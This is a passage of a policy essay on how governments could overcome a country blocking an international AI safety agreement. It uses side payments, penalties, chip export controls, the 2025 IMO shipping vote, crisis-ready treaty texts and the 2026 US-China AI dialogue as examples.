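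This condition could help governments that disagree about the danger. Suppose a country would lose 10 units of value from a pause. A government that sees a 5 percent chance of a pause expects to lose only 0.5 units by signing, while a more worried government gets the protection it wants. The sceptical government would struggle to argue that the treaty would stop harmless research, unless it distrusts the institutes.

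But the disagreement would then be about who runs the institutes and what counts as unacceptable. The tests would also require access to confidential models, which leading powers resist giving. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined, so it does not solve the problem of a leading power that refuses.

### When a payment encourages more refusals

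Suppose a deal is worth 20 in total to its supporters, and one blocker demands slightly more than 3 to let it pass. The supporters can afford to pay that. But if six other governments with vetoes see this and make the same demand, the payments total more than 21, which exceeds what the deal is worth to its supporters.

The European Union may have had this problem with Hungary. The day before a summit in December 2023, the European Commission released about €10 billion in frozen funds to Hungary, whose prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had threatened to block membership talks with Ukraine. At the summit, Orbán left the room while the other leaders approved the talks, but within hours he vetoed a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine. The Commission said it had released the money because Hungary had reformed its courts, so the payment may not have been a concession. In February 2024 Orbán accepted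 the aid package without another release of funds.

A payment is less likely to encourage imitators if every country with the same costs can claim it, as under the Montreal Protocol. Supporters can also pay in instalments as the objector carries out its duties. A private payment may prevent imitation for a while, but other delegations often find out, and those that cooperated without payment may then feel cheated.

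### When a penalty is not credible

A penalty fails as a threat if the objector expects the others to drop it. Suppose a penalty would leave its supporters worse off by 2 units and has a 30 percent chance of bringing in an objector whose participation is worth 5 units to them. The expected gain of 1.5 is less than the loss of 2, so they would do better to drop the penalty, unless they want to protect their reputation for later disputes.

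The EU's attempt to charge foreign airlines for their emissions shows how quickly supporters can retreat. From January 2012 it required airlines to hold emissions permits for all flights to and from its airports. China told its airlines not to take part and held up orders for Airbus aircraft. The US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply. That November the European Commission suspended the requirement for flights to and from countries outside Europe, saying it wanted to give global talks a chance.

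### Who controls chips, cloud capacity and markets

The table lists what governments could offer or withhold in negotiations on AI.

| Resource | Who controls it | Difficulty in using it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | American companies design most of them, and a Taiwanese company makes most of them | Supplying chips as a reward may add to the danger that the agreement should reduce |
| Machines for making those chips | One Dutch company makes the most advanced | It uses American parts, and the Netherlands depends on the United States for security |
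| Cloud capacity | Three American companies have about 60 percent of the world market | They must follow American policy |
| Critical minerals | China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths | Buyers may find other suppliers, and China loses sales |
| Large markets | The EU, the United States, China and India, among others | Users lose access to a model if its developer leaves the market |

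If the objector is a smaller country that needs American technology, the United States has a lot to offer or withhold. On 16 November 2026 it announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though firms based in the United States would be exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres abroad. If Washington wanted a safety agreement, it could use similar licences to reward or punish countries over it.

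If China is the objector, the United States would have to offer to relax its chip controls, because it already withholds its best chips. That offer may be losing value. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply chain. President Trump has also suggested allowing sales of more advanced chips in two or three years. If he does so without asking for anything in return, the United States could no longer offer those sales as a side payment.

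China can retaliate too. It could impose new controls on rare earths or reinstate its suspended ban on exports of minerals such as gallium, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Either step could also damage China's economy by ending the trade truce, so each government has a reason not to carry out its worst threats.

The hardest case is an American refusal, because the other governments would be pressuring their own supplier. Leicht suggests in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States might want something outside AI, such as factories, military bases or help with its export controls. But he also thinks Washington has become unwilling to make even small concessions in return for allies' help. Supporters might therefore provide these things and get little in return.

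They could instead require every model sold in their markets to meet the same safety standard. This is easier to defend than a penalty aimed at one country, and it protects their own citizens even if Washington never joins. It still risks retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations and to restrict exports of American chips to them.

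### The shipping vote of October 2025

A powerful objector without a veto can still use penalties to stop the others from going ahead. The United States did this at the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. In April 2025 the agency's members voted 63 to 16 to approve a plan to limit emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. The plan then needed the support of two-thirds of those voting in a further vote in October.

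A week before the October vote, three American cabinet secretaries published a list of measures the United States might take against countries that supported the plan. The measures included barring ships from American ports, extra port fees, visa restrictions on crews, and sanctions on officials. Countries such as Liberia and Panama had much to lose from a port ban because they earn money by registering foreign ships.

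On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed to adjourn the meeting for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Greece and Cyprus abstained, although the EU supported the plan. Nobody can tell how many votes the threats changed, since oil exporters had their own reasons to oppose the plan and some shipowners considered it too expensive. But if five of the 57 had voted the other way, the motion would have failed.

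The adjournment postponed the decision until late 2026. Such rules take effect about 16 months after adoption, so the plan could start in 2028 at the earliest, not in 2027 as its supporters had intended. The United States and its allies gained a delay of at least a year without having to win the argument over the plan.

The threats may have worked because a single vote rarely decides the result. Suppose a government would gain 3 from an agreement but thinks there is a 10% chance that its vote will be decisive. Its expected gain from voting for the agreement is then 0.3. A threatened penalty of 1 outweighs that, even if the government sees only a 50% chance that the United States will impose it.

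Supporters of an AI agreement could prepare for such pressure by promising to help any member that suffers a penalty. They could vote as a group, since punishing fifty countries hurts the objector more than punishing one. They could also require the same majority to postpone a decision as to adopt it. A secret ballot would make it harder to punish individual governments, but it would also hide each government's vote from its own citizens.

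### Preparing for a crisis

An accident could change an objector's payoffs more than any offer could. Suppose a serious AI accident makes the absence of rules so harmful that the objector's payoff from no deal falls from 4 to 0.5. It would then stop blocking, because a deal among the others gives it 2. But joining would still give it only 1, so it would stay out and free-ride. Supporters would need to offer a benefit or threaten a penalty worth more than 1 to persuade it to join.

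In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) recommend preparing for such a moment. They argue that agreements usually follow disasters. The Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, for example, led governments to agree that September on two conventions covering early warning and assistance after an accident.

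The Chatham House proposal is to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty texts in separate parts, with limits on unacceptable risks already agreed. Governments would also give their AI safety institutes the money and legal powers to respond to a crisis, develop ways to shut down a model, and set up private channels between rivals. Wilkinson and colleagues found that responses to past crises worked best when they could use existing institutions and expertise.

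Leicht also wants short proposals ready in advance, but his reasons are more pessimistic. He considers meaningful agreement before a crisis nearly impossible, partly because governments' views of AI change faster than diplomats can negotiate. When AI became politically important during the drafting of the EU's AI Act, for example, senior politicians reopened compromises that officials had already settled, and the law almost failed. He expects leaders to make narrow deals at emergency meetings, where they could take the parts they like from proposals already "in the drawer".

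Leicht's proposal and the Chatham House plan differ mainly in how much governments must agree on in advance. Researchers could write Leicht's texts without any government's approval. The Chatham House plan needs governments to agree on red lines and give institutions new powers before the crisis, and a blocker would have the same reasons to resist that as to resist a treaty. Supporters can start with texts like Leicht's and use them to find out which governments would accept more.

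A crisis can also produce bad rules. Leicht gives the example of the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators were under public pressure to punish Germany and sidelined their experts. After an AI accident, rival governments might blame each other, or conclude that they need stronger AI of their own for defence. A prepared text would help only if they still wanted to cooperate.

In September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The United States and China announced their incident channel the same week. The timing suggests that incidents can get governments to talk, though other causes were at work. None of this led to a limit on development, and the United States did not change its objection to global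 governance.

### What the US-China dialogue has changed

China and the US held the first round of the dialogue in September during trade talks, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it, and the next round was set for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of what they agreed. The two are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence. Neither quoted passage mentions limits on AI.

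Bessent expects the planned exchange of testing practices to cover advanced models before their release, according to Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, and neither government has explained how anyone would check it.

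The dialogue partly fits Leicht's prediction that Washington would be interested only in bilateral deals. It is also one of the private channels that the Chatham House report recommends. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who already know each other may be quicker to believe a warning that an attack came from a runaway system and not from the other government.

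It has done less to change what either country gains by refusing a treaty. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An exchange of testing methods might reduce each side's fear of cheating, because each would learn what the other can measure, but neither has agreed to let the other test its models.

The connection to trade could make side payments easier, because the officials who discuss AI also discuss tariffs, but it also means that trade disputes could disrupt the AI talks. The truce between the two countries lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and China has threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing now to keep the incident channel open even if the trade talks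 fail.
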